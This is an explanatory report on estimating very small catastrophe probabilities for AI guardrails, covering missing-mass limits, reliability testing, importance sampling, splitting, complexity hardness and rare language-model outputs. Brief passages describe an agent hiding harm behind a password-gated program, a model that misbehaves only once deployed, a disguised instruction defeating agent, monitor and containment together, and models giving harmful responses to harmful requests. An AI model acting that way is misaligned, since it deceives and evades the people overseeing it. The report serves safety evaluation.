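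No such general guarantee exists for relative error. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator of the missing mass can achieve an arbitrarily small relative error, with high probability, for every distribution. This holds even if the sample can be arbitrarily large and its size can depend on the distribution.

Mossel and Ohannessian's proof starts from outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After the first outcome, it splits each probability between a pair of neighbouring outcomes, giving a quarter to one and three quarters to the other, in either order. Two such distributions can agree up to some pair and order that pair in opposite ways. At a suitable sample size, there is a small but fixed chance that both produce the same sample, containing every outcome up to the first member of the pair and nothing beyond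 it. Any estimator then gives the same answer for both distributions, although the missing mass is 7/5 times as large for one as for the other. Choosing the order of each pair in turn to make the estimator fail produces a single distribution on which it fails at infinitely many sample sizes.

A ratio of 7/5 is small enough for a guardrail that only needs to be within a factor of two, but the same argument gives larger ratios for distributions that fall more steeply. If each pair has a hundredth of the probability of the pair before it, and one member gets 1% of the pair's probability, the two missing masses differ by a factor of about 50. Any single answer is then at least seven times too high or too low for one of the distributions.

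Assumptions about the tail can make the missing mass learnable again. Mossel and Ohannessian cite a result that the relative error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks to zero if the expected number of outcomes seen exactly once grows without limit as the sample grows. This condition holds for power laws, which roughly describe word frequencies, and for some distributions with lighter tails, as long as their probabilities fall more slowly than in a geometric distribution. In a geometric distribution, each probability is a fixed fraction of the one before, and the number of outcomes seen once stays roughly constant as the sample grows, so the estimate always depends on only a few outcomes.

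A strong enough assumption about the shape of the distribution also works. If developers know the distribution is exactly geometric, they can estimate its single parameter from the common outcomes and calculate the missing mass from that. The accuracy depends on the assumption holding in a region where they have no data. Mossel and Ohannessian prove a parallel result for continuous quantities. Without assumptions, nobody can estimate the probability that the next value will exceed the largest so far to within a small relative error. An example is the probability that the next accident will kill more people than the worst one on record.

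### How much probability is badly underestimated?

Outcomes that do occur in the sample can also be far more probable than their observed frequency. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy, and the deviations of the missing mass*, studies the underestimated mass, the total true probability of all outcomes whose observed frequency is at most a quarter of their true probability. It includes the missing mass, since an outcome that never occurs in the sample has an observed frequency of zero.

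Mourtada proves that, with probability at least 1 − 8*δ*, the underestimated mass is at most

(336*s* + 6,796 ln(1/*δ*))/*n*,

where *s* is roughly the number of outcomes with a probability near 112/*n*. Much more probable outcomes occur too often for a fourfold underestimate to be likely, and much rarer ones usually contribute little in total. With these constants, limiting the underestimated mass to one in a million with 95% confidence takes at least 34 billion samples. The constants are probably far from the best possible. Mourtada also proves a lower limit, which for most distributions is about 1.5 million samples.

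A small underestimated mass does not guarantee that any particular estimate is accurate. An underestimated mass of 1e-5 could consist entirely of one catastrophe with that probability. With a million samples, though, there is only a 0.3% chance that the catastrophe's observed frequency is at most a quarter of its true probability.

Mourtada notes that if an outcome is much rarer than 1/*n*, the sample usually contains no information about its probability's order of magnitude beyond this upper limit. Any positive estimate must then come from an assumption. Laplace's rule, for example, adds one to every count. After ten million trials without a catastrophe, it gives a probability of about 1e-7, whether the true probability is 1e-7 or 1e-12.

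### Regression with few catastrophes

Developers rarely have millions of trials of one kind of action, so they would fit a model that pools data from different kinds. Logistic regression, the standard choice for yes/no outcomes, models the log-odds as a weighted sum of an action's features plus a constant called the intercept. Pooling lets a model estimate the risk of an action that nobody has tried, but the data still needs to include catastrophes.

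Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that the variance of the estimated weights is inversely proportional to the number of events, not the size of the dataset. If ten million records contain ten catastrophes, adding ten million harmless records from safer situations makes the weights only slightly more precise.

Developers can therefore discard most of the harmless records without losing much information. If they keep one in a thousand, the odds of catastrophe in the remaining data are a thousand times too high, but developers can correct this by subtracting ln(1,000), or 6.9, from the estimated log-odds. However, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021) warn in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* that keeping only as many harmless records as catastrophes loses information.

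A lower limit on the error comes from Faletto and Bien (2023), in *Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds*. If no action in the data has a risk above *p*, the mean squared relative error of a logistic regression on a large sample of *n* records is at least about

(1 − *p*)/(*np*),

divided by a constant that depends on the features. Apart from the constant, this is the square of the relative standard error for simple counting, so regression runs into the same obstacle as events become rarer.

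The usual fit also tends to underestimate the log-odds of rare events. In a model with only an intercept, the bias averages about 1/(2*np*), excluding samples with no events. With ten expected events, this lowers the estimated risk by about 5%, which is small compared with the relative standard error of 32%. With one or two expected events, both the bias and the standard error are serious problems.

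To make up for the scarcity of rare events, Faletto and Bien use data on more common events that lead up to them. For example, an online shopper may click on an advertisement but only occasionally buys something. If the same features influence both steps in the same way, a model can estimate their weights from the many clicks and needs the few purchases only to estimate the intercept. Faletto and Bien's method, PRESTO, lets the weights differ between steps but penalizes the differences. In their experiments on artificial and real data, it could estimate rare probabilities better than either a separate regression on the rare event or a model with identical weights at every step.

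A guardrail's designers could try the same with minor incidents, serious incidents and catastrophes, but they would still need some catastrophes, or a further assumption, to determine the last intercept. Minor incidents may also have different causes from catastrophes. Faletto and Bien point out a similar problem with car sales, where some people take test drives out of curiosity and never mean to buy.

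### What engineers found about testing

Software engineers had to deal with probabilities this small when computers began to control aircraft. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that must have at most a 1e-9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the system only just meets that requirement, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

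Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli used failure data from six programs to extrapolate how fast each became more reliable as programmers removed bugs. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to failure only 3.6-fold.

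Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a period without failures implies for someone with no earlier information about the system. After a failure-free time *t*₀, the Bayesian probability of surviving a further time *t* is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

So the system has only an even chance of running as long again without failing. By the same formula, after a million harmless actions under a guardrail, there is an even chance that the next million will also be harmless. Strong earlier evidence would improve the odds, but most of the confidence would then have to come from that evidence rather than from the test. For example, if the target is a million hours and the system has been tested for 1,000, the assessor essentially has to believe before testing that the system will meet the target.

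A good record with earlier systems adds only limited evidence that the next one will succeed. If a development method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and the assessor started with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next system succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%.

The difficulty depends on how many decisions a system makes and how fast developers can test them. Butler and Finelli estimated that, at a tenth of a second per test, developers would have to test a system that makes ten decisions a second for over a million years before they could expect one failure at the required reliability. A system that makes one decision a month would need 16 days. At the same testing speed, a guardrail's developers could run three million simulated actions in three and a half days on one machine.

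Such tests may be inaccurate. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test setup, and about the program that judges whether each result is correct, then become more important. If that program misses every failure of a certain kind, three million clean tests provide no evidence about those failures. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini observed that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are improbable enough to permit operation are often wrong.

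### Multiplying the stages of an accident

A more promising way to estimate a tiny probability is to break it into larger ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI agent to propose a harmful action, a monitor to miss it, and a containment system to fail. If these failures have probabilities of 1%, 1% and 0.1%, and are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1e-7.

For small errors, the squared relative error of the product roughly equals the sum of the squared relative errors of its factors. Developers could run 3,000 tests of the agent, 3,000 of the monitor and 30,000 of the containment system, which would give about 30 failures of each. The product would then have a relative standard error of about 32%. Testing the whole system directly would take about 100 million trials to reach that accuracy.

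The saving depends on using the right conditional probabilities. The monitor's failure rate must be measured on actions the agent would propose, and the containment system's must be measured on cases where both of the others have failed. If developers measure each rate on ordinary cases and multiply them, they assume that the failures are independent.

Now suppose that one case in 100,000 contains something that makes all three fail together, such as a disguised instruction. The true risk is then about 1e-5, but the product of the separate failure rates is still 1e-7, as in the running example. Separate tests would be unlikely to reveal the shared cause, because it accounts for only one in a thousand of the agent's and monitor's failures and one in a hundred of the containment system's. The containment system would fail in 9% of cases where the agent and the monitor had both failed, instead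 of 0.1%, but ordinary testing produces such a case only about once in 9,000 runs. Simulation methods such as splitting, which restart many runs from a partial failure, can produce more such cases.

Engineers once hoped to reach very high reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions fail independently, each on one input in a million, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Without independence, the probability of joint failure adds directly to the system's failure rate, so developers have to show that it is tiny too. In one of their examples, each version fails with a probability of 1e-5 per hour, and two versions fail together with a probability of 1e-7 per hour. A hundred years of testing would probably produce no joint failure, and an engineer who assumed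 independence would put the system's failure rate at 3e-10 per hour.

In the best-known test of independence, which Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that different teams make similar mistakes and that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. For example, suppose 1% of inputs each give every version a 10% chance of failing, and the rest cause no failures. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. Even if the teams never influenced each other, two versions fail together on one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

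AI components trained on similar data could easily share difficult inputs in this way. Without assuming anything about how their failures are related, we can conclude from the rates of 1%, 1% and 0.1% only that the risk of catastrophe is at most 0.1%, which is a thousand times the refusal threshold.

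## How do simulation methods reach a fixed relative error, and when is that out of reach?

Counting how often an event occurs is a slow way to estimate a tiny probability, because nearly all the trials end harmlessly. If developers have a model that they can run at will and partly understand, they can steer the runs towards the rare event and correct for the steering afterwards. A few hundred runs may then be enough. The result is the event's probability under the model, so it may be wrong if the model is wrong.

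### Standards of efficiency

Suppose each run of a simulation produces a number *Z* whose expected value is the true probability *p*. In plain sampling, *Z* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let *v* be the variance of *Z* divided by *p*². The average of *Z* over *n* independent runs has a relative standard error of √(*v*/*n*), so reducing that error to 10% takes 100*v* runs. In plain sampling, *v* is (1 − *p*)/*p*, or about a million for a one-in-a-million event.

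Researchers classify better methods by what happens to *v* as the event gets rarer. A method has bounded relative error if *v* stays below some fixed limit however small *p* becomes, so one sample size is enough for every level of rarity. *Efficient Estimation in the Tails of Gaussian Copulas* (2016) explains that a weaker standard, logarithmic efficiency, has become popular because such methods are hard to find. Logarithmic efficiency allows *v* to grow, but more slowly than any positive power of 1/*p*. Formally, the ratio of ln E[*Z*²] to ln *p* must tend to 2.

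Under vanishing relative error, *v* shrinks to zero as the event becomes rarer, so a fixed number of runs gives an increasingly accurate estimate. *Efficient simulation for dependent rare events with applications to extremes* (2016) points out that vanishing relative error implies bounded relative error, which implies logarithmic efficiency. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) notes that methods for light-tailed distributions, such as the normal, seldom achieve vanishing relative error.

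### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, under which the event is common, and gives each draw a weight that undoes the change. Take a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the event that it is at least 4.75. The probability of this event is 1.02e-6. The method has three steps:

1. Draw *x* from a normal distribution centred at 4.75 instead of 0, so that about half of the draws are hits.
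2. Compute the weight *w*(*x*), which is the original density at *x* divided by the new one. With *c* = 4.75, this equals *e*^(−*cx* + *c*²/2).
3. Set *Z* to *w*(*x*) if *x* is at least 4.75 and to 0 otherwise, and average *Z* over all the draws.

The average is correct because a value that the new distribution produces a thousand times too often gets a weight of one thousandth. A hit at 4.75 has a weight of 1.26e-5, and hits further out have smaller weights. The average weight of a hit is about 2.0e-6, and since half the draws are hits, the overall average is 1.02e-6.

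The number of draws needed depends on the average of *Z*². Under the new distribution, this equals the average of *w*(*x*) over the event under the original one, since one factor of *w* turns the new density back into the old. Write *T*(*z*) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. Completing the square in the exponent gives *e*^(*c*²) × *T*(2*c*), and therefore

*v* = *e*^(*c*²) × *T*(2*c*)/*T*(*c*)² − 1.

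For *c* = 4.75, the three quantities are 6.29e9, 1.05e-21 and 1.02e-6, so *v* is about 5.4. A relative standard error of 10% then takes about 540 draws, compared with roughly 100 million with plain sampling. For large *c*, *v* grows in proportion to *c*, so the method is logarithmically efficient but doesn't have bounded relative error. The growth is very slow, though, and a probability of 1e-12 takes only about 810 draws for the same error.

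The ideal sampling distribution would be the original distribution restricted to the event. Every draw would then land in the event and have a weight of exactly *p*, so a single draw would be enough. But *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (Huang, 2013) explains that computing this weight requires knowing *p*. Practical methods therefore look for a distribution close to the ideal one. The cross-entropy method, for example, searches a family of convenient distributions for the one that minimises the KL divergence, with the ideal distribution as the first argument.

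### Multilevel splitting

Even when developers don't know where the rare event lies, they may be able to tell when a run is getting closer to it. Multilevel splitting measures this progress with a score. The approach dates from the 1950s, when physicists used it to study particle transmission and polymer shapes, according to Cérou and Guyader's *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014).

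Suppose developers place six levels along the score so that a run that has reached one level has a 10% chance of reaching the next. The event occurs when a run reaches the sixth level, so its probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The program starts *n* runs and records the fraction that reach the first level. It copies the successful runs until there are *n* again, continues each copy with fresh randomness, and records the fraction that reach the second level. It repeats this through the sixth level, then multiplies the six fractions to estimate the event's probability.

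If the runs at each level were independent, the squared relative error of each fraction would be 0.9/(0.1*n*), or 9/*n*. These add up to 54/*n* for the product of all six fractions. A relative standard error of 10% would therefore require 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total, about 3,000 times fewer than plain sampling.

Equal steps are best. If one of the six steps had a probability of 0.001 and the other five were equal, the total would be 1,014/*n*, and the developers would need 19 times as many runs. Developers rarely know in advance where to place the levels, so adaptive versions choose them during the simulation. Cérou and Guyader prove that with many runs, this is as precise as using the best fixed levels.

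More levels help too. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) gives the limit of the squared relative error for many equal levels as ln(1/*p*)/*n*, which is 13.8/*n* in this example. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, study a version that repeatedly discards the run with the lowest score and replaces it with one above that score. Ignoring the cost of sorting, the number of draws needed for a relative standard error of *ε* is about

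ln(1/*p*) × (1 + ln(1/*p*))/*ε*².

For a one-in-a-million event and an error of 10%, that is about 20,500 draws. A probability of 1e-12 takes only four times as many.

These figures assume that the program can draw independent runs from beyond any level, which Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset call a severe limitation in practice. Copies of the same run share a history, so if all the successful runs descend from a few earlier runs, the later fractions are much less certain than the formula would have us believe.

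### A union of known events

Richard Karp and Michael Luby published a method in 1983 that achieves bounded relative error when an event can happen in several known ways. It requires the probability of each way and a program that can sample outcomes in which that way occurs. Adding the probabilities gives the union bound, which is too high if two or more ways can occur together, and the method estimates how much too high it is.

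Suppose two failures each have a probability of 6e-7 and occur together with a probability of 2e-7. The union bound is 1.2e-6, and the true probability of at least one failure is 1e-6. The program picks one of the failures at random, in proportion to its probability, and samples an outcome in which that failure occurs. It then records the union bound divided by *S*, the number of failures in the outcome. An outcome with both failures can come up through either one, so it appears twice as often as it should, but dividing by *S* corrects for this by halving the recorded value.

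In this example, a third of the sampled outcomes contain both failures. The average of 1/*S* is 5/6, and multiplying it by 1.2e-6 gives 1e-6. Here *v* is 0.08, so eight draws give a relative standard error of 10%.

Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2018), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, prove that with *J* events, whatever their overlaps,

*v* ≤ (*J* + 1/*J* − 2)/4.

With 100 events, a 10% relative error requires at most 2,450 draws, however rare the events are. If the overlaps become negligible as the events get rarer, *v* tends to zero.

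| Method | Runs for 10% error at 1e-6 | Runs for 10% error at 1e-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 100 million | 100 trillion |
| Splitting, steps of 0.1, independent runs | 32,400 | 130,000 |
| Importance sampling, normal tail | 540 | 810 |
| Karp–Luby, 100 events, worst case | 2,450 | 2,450 |

Owen and colleagues applied the method to electricity grids, where a failure occurs when the phase difference between two connected points exceeds a limit. Their model of the Polish grid in winter had 326 randomly varying inputs and 5,772 possible failures. With 10,000 draws, they estimated the probability of at least one failure at 3.7e-23, with a relative standard error of 0.24%. With a stricter limit on the phase difference, the estimate was 3.9e-7.

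The grid was a fairly easy case, because the failures seldom overlapped. The most likely single failure had a probability of 3.6e-23 and the union bound was 4.2e-23, so the overall failure probability was known to within 17% before any sampling. These numbers also depend on a simplified linear model of the grid with normally distributed inputs.

The method is attractive for a guardrail because it can underestimate the probability of failure by only a limited amount. If the program never draws an outcome with two failures, it returns the union bound, which is an overestimate. But that guarantee covers only the failures on the list.

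### When the sampler misses a route

An importance sampler that misses one route to the event usually gives an estimate that is too low, and its apparent error can be small. The running example can arise this way. Suppose a catastrophe happens if a standard normal variable is above 5.20 (probability 1e-7) or below −4.27 (probability 9.9e-6), so the true risk is 1e-5. The developers know only about the upper route, so they sample from a normal distribution centred at 5.20.

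After 590 draws, the developers' estimate is about 1e-7, with a measured relative standard error of 10%. The chance that a draw falls below −4.27 is about 1.4e-21, so the lower route will almost certainly never appear, and the developers will see no sign of a problem in their data. The estimate is still technically unbiased, because a draw from the lower route would have a weight of at least 3e15, and averaged over all possible samples, these weights make up the missing 9.9e-6. But while the developers measure *v* as 5.9, its true value is about 4e21, far worse than the 100,000 of plain sampling.

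*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result for a normal variable with an upper and a lower route. As the event gets rarer, the true *v* grows exponentially with the distance to the upper route. But with any practical number of draws, the estimate settles at the probability of the route the sampler knows, and the measured error stays small.

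Once the developers know both routes, they can centre half of the draws at 5.20 and half at −4.27, and compute the weights from the mixture. About 1,040 draws then give the true risk of 1e-5 to within 10%. They could also have discovered the problem with 300,000 ordinary runs, which is enough to tell a risk of 1e-5 from one of 1e-7. That check is practical only because the missed route is fairly likely. If the true risk were 1e-10 and the estimate 1e-12, it would take 30 billion runs.

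Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that missing a route to the rare event is often harmless. In their example, a sum of 30 random terms, the omitted route contributed only about two millionths of the total probability. The sampler's theoretical variance was very high, but only because of draws that almost never occur. They propose judging a method by how likely it is to come close to the truth with a moderate number of draws, and prove that covering the most likely routes meets this standard when the event is sufficiently rare.

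Their own experiments also include a case where the missed route matters. A random walk of ten steps could cross an upper or a lower limit with equal probability. A sampler aimed only at the upper limit estimated the crossing probability at 1.17e-6 (95% interval ±0.11e-6), while one that covered both routes estimated 2.26e-6. A factor-of-two error may be tolerable, but the error would be larger if the missed routes carried more of the probability. Developers can therefore rely on the argument that minor routes don't matter only if they have already found the major ones.

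Other methods can fail in the same way. Owen and colleagues tested a sampler that picks random directions from the centre of a normal distribution and calculates how likely the event is along each. On a two-dimensional problem it was accurate to about 15 digits. On 200 problems with 20 to 500 dimensions, its estimate was usually below a known lower limit, the probability of the likeliest single failure, and once it was more than 10^30 times below that limit. The sampler does badly in high dimensions because very few directions lead anywhere near the event.

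Splitting can miss some routes to the catastrophe if its score measures progress along only one. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that a properly implemented version is unbiased for any score. In their experiments, however, different scores could give confidence intervals that did not overlap when there were too few repetitions, a problem known as apparent bias. Since the correct answer is the same for every score, they recommend comparing the estimates from several. The estimates can still agree if all the scores ignore the same route.

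Arief and colleagues suggest estimating an upper bound instead. Their method trains a neural network to mark a region that contains every dangerous input, then uses importance sampling to estimate that region's probability. If the network is poor, the region is too large and the estimate is too high, which is the safer error for a guardrail. But the guarantee assumes that any input more extreme than a dangerous one is also dangerous. This may hold for the speed of an oncoming car, but the text of a plan has no obvious equivalent.

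### Additive and relative approximation in complexity theory

Finding every route can be very hard. Bai and colleagues estimated how often random noise would make a small neural network misread a handwritten digit. The network had only two layers of 20 neurons, yet finding the first 100 routes took a week. In this case the most likely route was enough to match the results of plain sampling, but complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that any efficient method works for every model.

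If a program makes random choices and then accepts or rejects, we can always estimate its acceptance probability to within a chosen additive error by running it repeatedly, because the number of runs needed depends only on that error and the confidence required.

Relative approximation is different because an estimate within a factor of two is zero exactly when the true probability is zero. The program could choose random true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula and accept if they make the formula true. Estimating its acceptance probability to within a factor of two would then show whether any assignment of values works. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. With 100 variables, the probability could be zero or 2^−100, about 8e-31, and no practical number of runs could distinguish these two cases.

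An efficient method that could estimate the probability for every such program to within a fixed relative error could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve them all, even if it makes random choices.

The Karp–Luby method avoids the obstacle because it applies to formulas of a special form, which are true when at least one of a list of simple conditions holds. Each condition fixes the values of a few variables, so it is easy to check whether it can hold and to sample assignments that satisfy it. Counting the satisfying assignments exactly is still as hard as for arbitrary formulas, but approximating the count to within a fixed relative error takes little computation.

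### Bayesian networks

In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby extended the hardness result to Bayesian networks in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard*. A Bayesian network represents variables as nodes joined by arrows, with a table for each node that lists its probabilities given the values of its parents. A formula can be encoded as a network in which each variable is a fair coin, each part of the formula has a node, and a final node is true when the whole formula is true. The probability that the final node is true is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so approximating that probability to within any factor is NP-hard.

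For conditional probabilities, Dagum and Luby proved that even additive approximation is hard if the error must be below one half. Suppose a program could estimate, with error below one half, the probability that a formula's first variable is true given that the formula is true. If the estimate is at least one half, the real probability is above zero, so some satisfying assignment makes the variable true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below one, so some satisfying assignment makes the variable false. The program can set the variable to that value and repeat the process with the next one. After the last variable, it has a satisfying assignment, if one exists. This matters for a guardrail, which would have to estimate the probability of harm given everything it has observed.

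*An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (1997) gives conditions under which relative approximation is efficient. The query and the evidence must contain few nodes, and changing the values of a node's parents must change the node's probabilities by at most a moderate factor.

Suppose, for example, that the probability of a catastrophe is between 5e-7 and 5e-6 whatever the values of its parents. A program can sample the parents and average the probabilities in the table, without waiting for a catastrophe. Since these probabilities differ by at most a factor of ten, *v* is at most 2.03, and about 200 runs give a relative standard error of 10%. But if the catastrophe is impossible except under one rare combination of parents, the factor is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The network that encodes a formula is one such case, because its tables contain only zeros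 and ones, except for those of the coins.

### Stockmeyer's result

Estimating the number of solutions to an NP problem to within any chosen factor is not much harder than finding one solution. Larry Stockmeyer showed in *The Complexity of Approximate Counting* (1983) that a randomised program can do this efficiently if it has access to a solver for NP problems.

A common version of the argument adds random conditions to the formula. Each condition requires an even (or odd) number of the variables in a random subset to be true, which removes about half of the remaining satisfying assignments. Suppose a formula with 40 variables has 2^20 satisfying assignments, so that a random assignment succeeds with probability 2^−20, or about 9.5e-7. After roughly 20 random conditions, the solver will usually report that no satisfying assignment is left. The program can then estimate the original count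 as about 2^20.

The first estimate may be off by a factor of, say, 16, but the program can improve it by applying the method to ten separate copies of the formula at once. Together, the copies have the original number of solutions raised to the tenth power, so estimating that power to within a factor of 16 gives the original number to within a factor of 1.32.

Exact counting is thought to be much harder than this. A good search tool can be turned into a good estimator. Existing solvers handle many large formulas from engineering but fail on some much smaller ones.

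### What hardness means for a particular model

The hardness results apply to methods that must work on every program or network, and they describe how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. They make it unlikely that a general method can match the efficiency of the table's lower rows, where the computation hardly rises as the probability falls. Plain sampling can still estimate a one-in-a-million probability for any program in about 100 million runs.

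Conditioning on observed evidence can greatly increase the number of runs plain sampling needs. If the evidence has probability 10^-9 under the model, only about one run in a billion matches it, so collecting 100 million matching runs takes about 10^17 runs in total.

We also can't infer much about any single model from a worst-case result. The normal tail and the Polish grid are easy, and a trained neural network may have enough structure to be easy too. Developers would have to show that their own model does, for example by proving that they have listed every route or that no hidden condition can change the risk by more than a known factor.

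The worst case is more realistic when an agent chooses what the guardrail must assess. For example, an agent could write a program that does harm only when given a secret password, and store the password only in scrambled form, as ordinary login systems do. Tests on random inputs would show no harm, and finding the input that triggers it would be as hard as cracking the password.

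## How well can the probability of rare language-model outputs be estimated?

Researchers can now estimate the probability of some language-model outputs to within about a factor of ten, even when that probability is close to one in a billion. None of their studies shows a method that reliably gets within a factor of two for outputs that rare.

Language models are a favourable case for rare-event estimation because developers can run the exact model as often as they like and read off the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The randomness can come from the input or from the model choosing its response to a fixed prompt at random.

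### Rare outputs on random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, studied three small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. Each input was a random string of tokens, drawn independently from one of eight sources, such as English words or Python code. The model always output its highest-scoring token, and the task was to estimate how often this would be a particular target token.

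To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs from each source. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1e-9 and 1e-5. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of each helpful input token independently, while the other took a random walk through whole inputs, which let it find helpful combinations of tokens. Two other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity. The simpler one fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

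Wu and Hilton report the average squared error of the logarithms, and its square root gives a typical factor of error for each method.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

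The best method for each model was typically wrong by a factor of four to six. The most accurate combination of model, source and method was still typically wrong by a factor of 2.7. The random walk did best on the largest model, which Wu and Hilton attribute to stronger interactions between tokens in larger models.

These figures make the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates to fit the known true probabilities, which also replaced estimates of zero with a positive number. When Parulekar and Liu ran the same benchmark without this adjustment, the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had never found an input that produced those tokens.

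The benchmark can't confirm accuracy to within a factor of two for the rarest outputs either. Parulekar and Liu put the relative standard error of the reference value at about 48% for a probability of 1e-9.

### Estimating without an example

Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it finds at least one input that produces the rare output. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives an example where finding such an input is infeasible. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can recover the input from it. The probability of a particular hash is still easy to estimate. It is about 2^−256, because the hash behaves like a random 256-bit number.

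ARC therefore remains interested in activation extrapolation, although importance sampling did better in its experiments. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The method that recombines them, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, has three steps:

1. Run the model on 65,000 random inputs and record the activations just before the final step.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs.
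3. Combine every first part with every second part, and count how many of the 4.3 billion combinations would produce the target token.

If the two parts contribute equally to the output, the method needs only about 1/√*p* runs to find an event with probability *p*, or about 32,000 for a probability of 1e-9. But it treats the parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton used many more runs, the error stopped falling while it was still higher than that of importance sampling, so the independence assumption caused the remaining error, not a lack of data.

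ARC also hopes to use such estimates in training, where developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad outputs and train on the ones they find. An estimate that doesn't depend on finding such inputs might also reduce bad behaviour on inputs that nobody can find. ARC is particularly concerned about a model that looks for signs of whether it is being tested and misbehaves only after deployment.

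Hilton has since worked on a more theoretical version of this idea with Wilson Wu, Paul Christiano and others. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method in that group's 2026 paper estimates a network's output without running any samples, by tracking the mean, the variance and finer measures of the shape of the activations' distribution from layer to layer. For wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, this can outperform ordinary sampling, including for rare events. The result does not cover trained networks, which are the ones developers need to assess.

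Parulekar and Liu's method applies splitting to the activations. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to them, then moves a population of simulated activations step by step towards the region where the target token has the highest score. This avoids many of the zero estimates that importance sampling produced.

Whether splitting is better than recombining activations depends on the loss. Splitting was more accurate on all three models by squared error of logarithms. Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, and recombination scored better on it because recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. A guardrail's designers might therefore choose recombination despite its larger squared log error, if they could tolerate the needless refusals that overestimates cause.

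Neither method was consistently accurate. Parulekar and Liu report that errors varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4 to 1,300. Repeated estimates for the same token varied much less, so repeating an estimate would not reveal most of the error. They traced some of the splitting method's severe underestimates to the fitted distribution, which had the wrong shape in the tail. The method can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

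### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

In normal use, a language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so one prompt can lead to many different responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five models with safety training on 313 harmful requests. When Microsoft's Phi-4 always picked the most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.0% of the requests. With 10,000 random responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 27% of them. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 1.6% and 74%.

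Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities using importance sampling, drawing responses from an altered version of each model that produces harmful responses more often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1e-4.

These comparisons provide little evidence about rarer responses. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, so the smallest nonzero value is 1e-4, and Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference value was zero. Even a reference value of 1e-3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.8e-4 to 1.8e-3. The method also produced much lower estimates, including one of 5e-12, but 10,000 samples are too few to check whether they are right.

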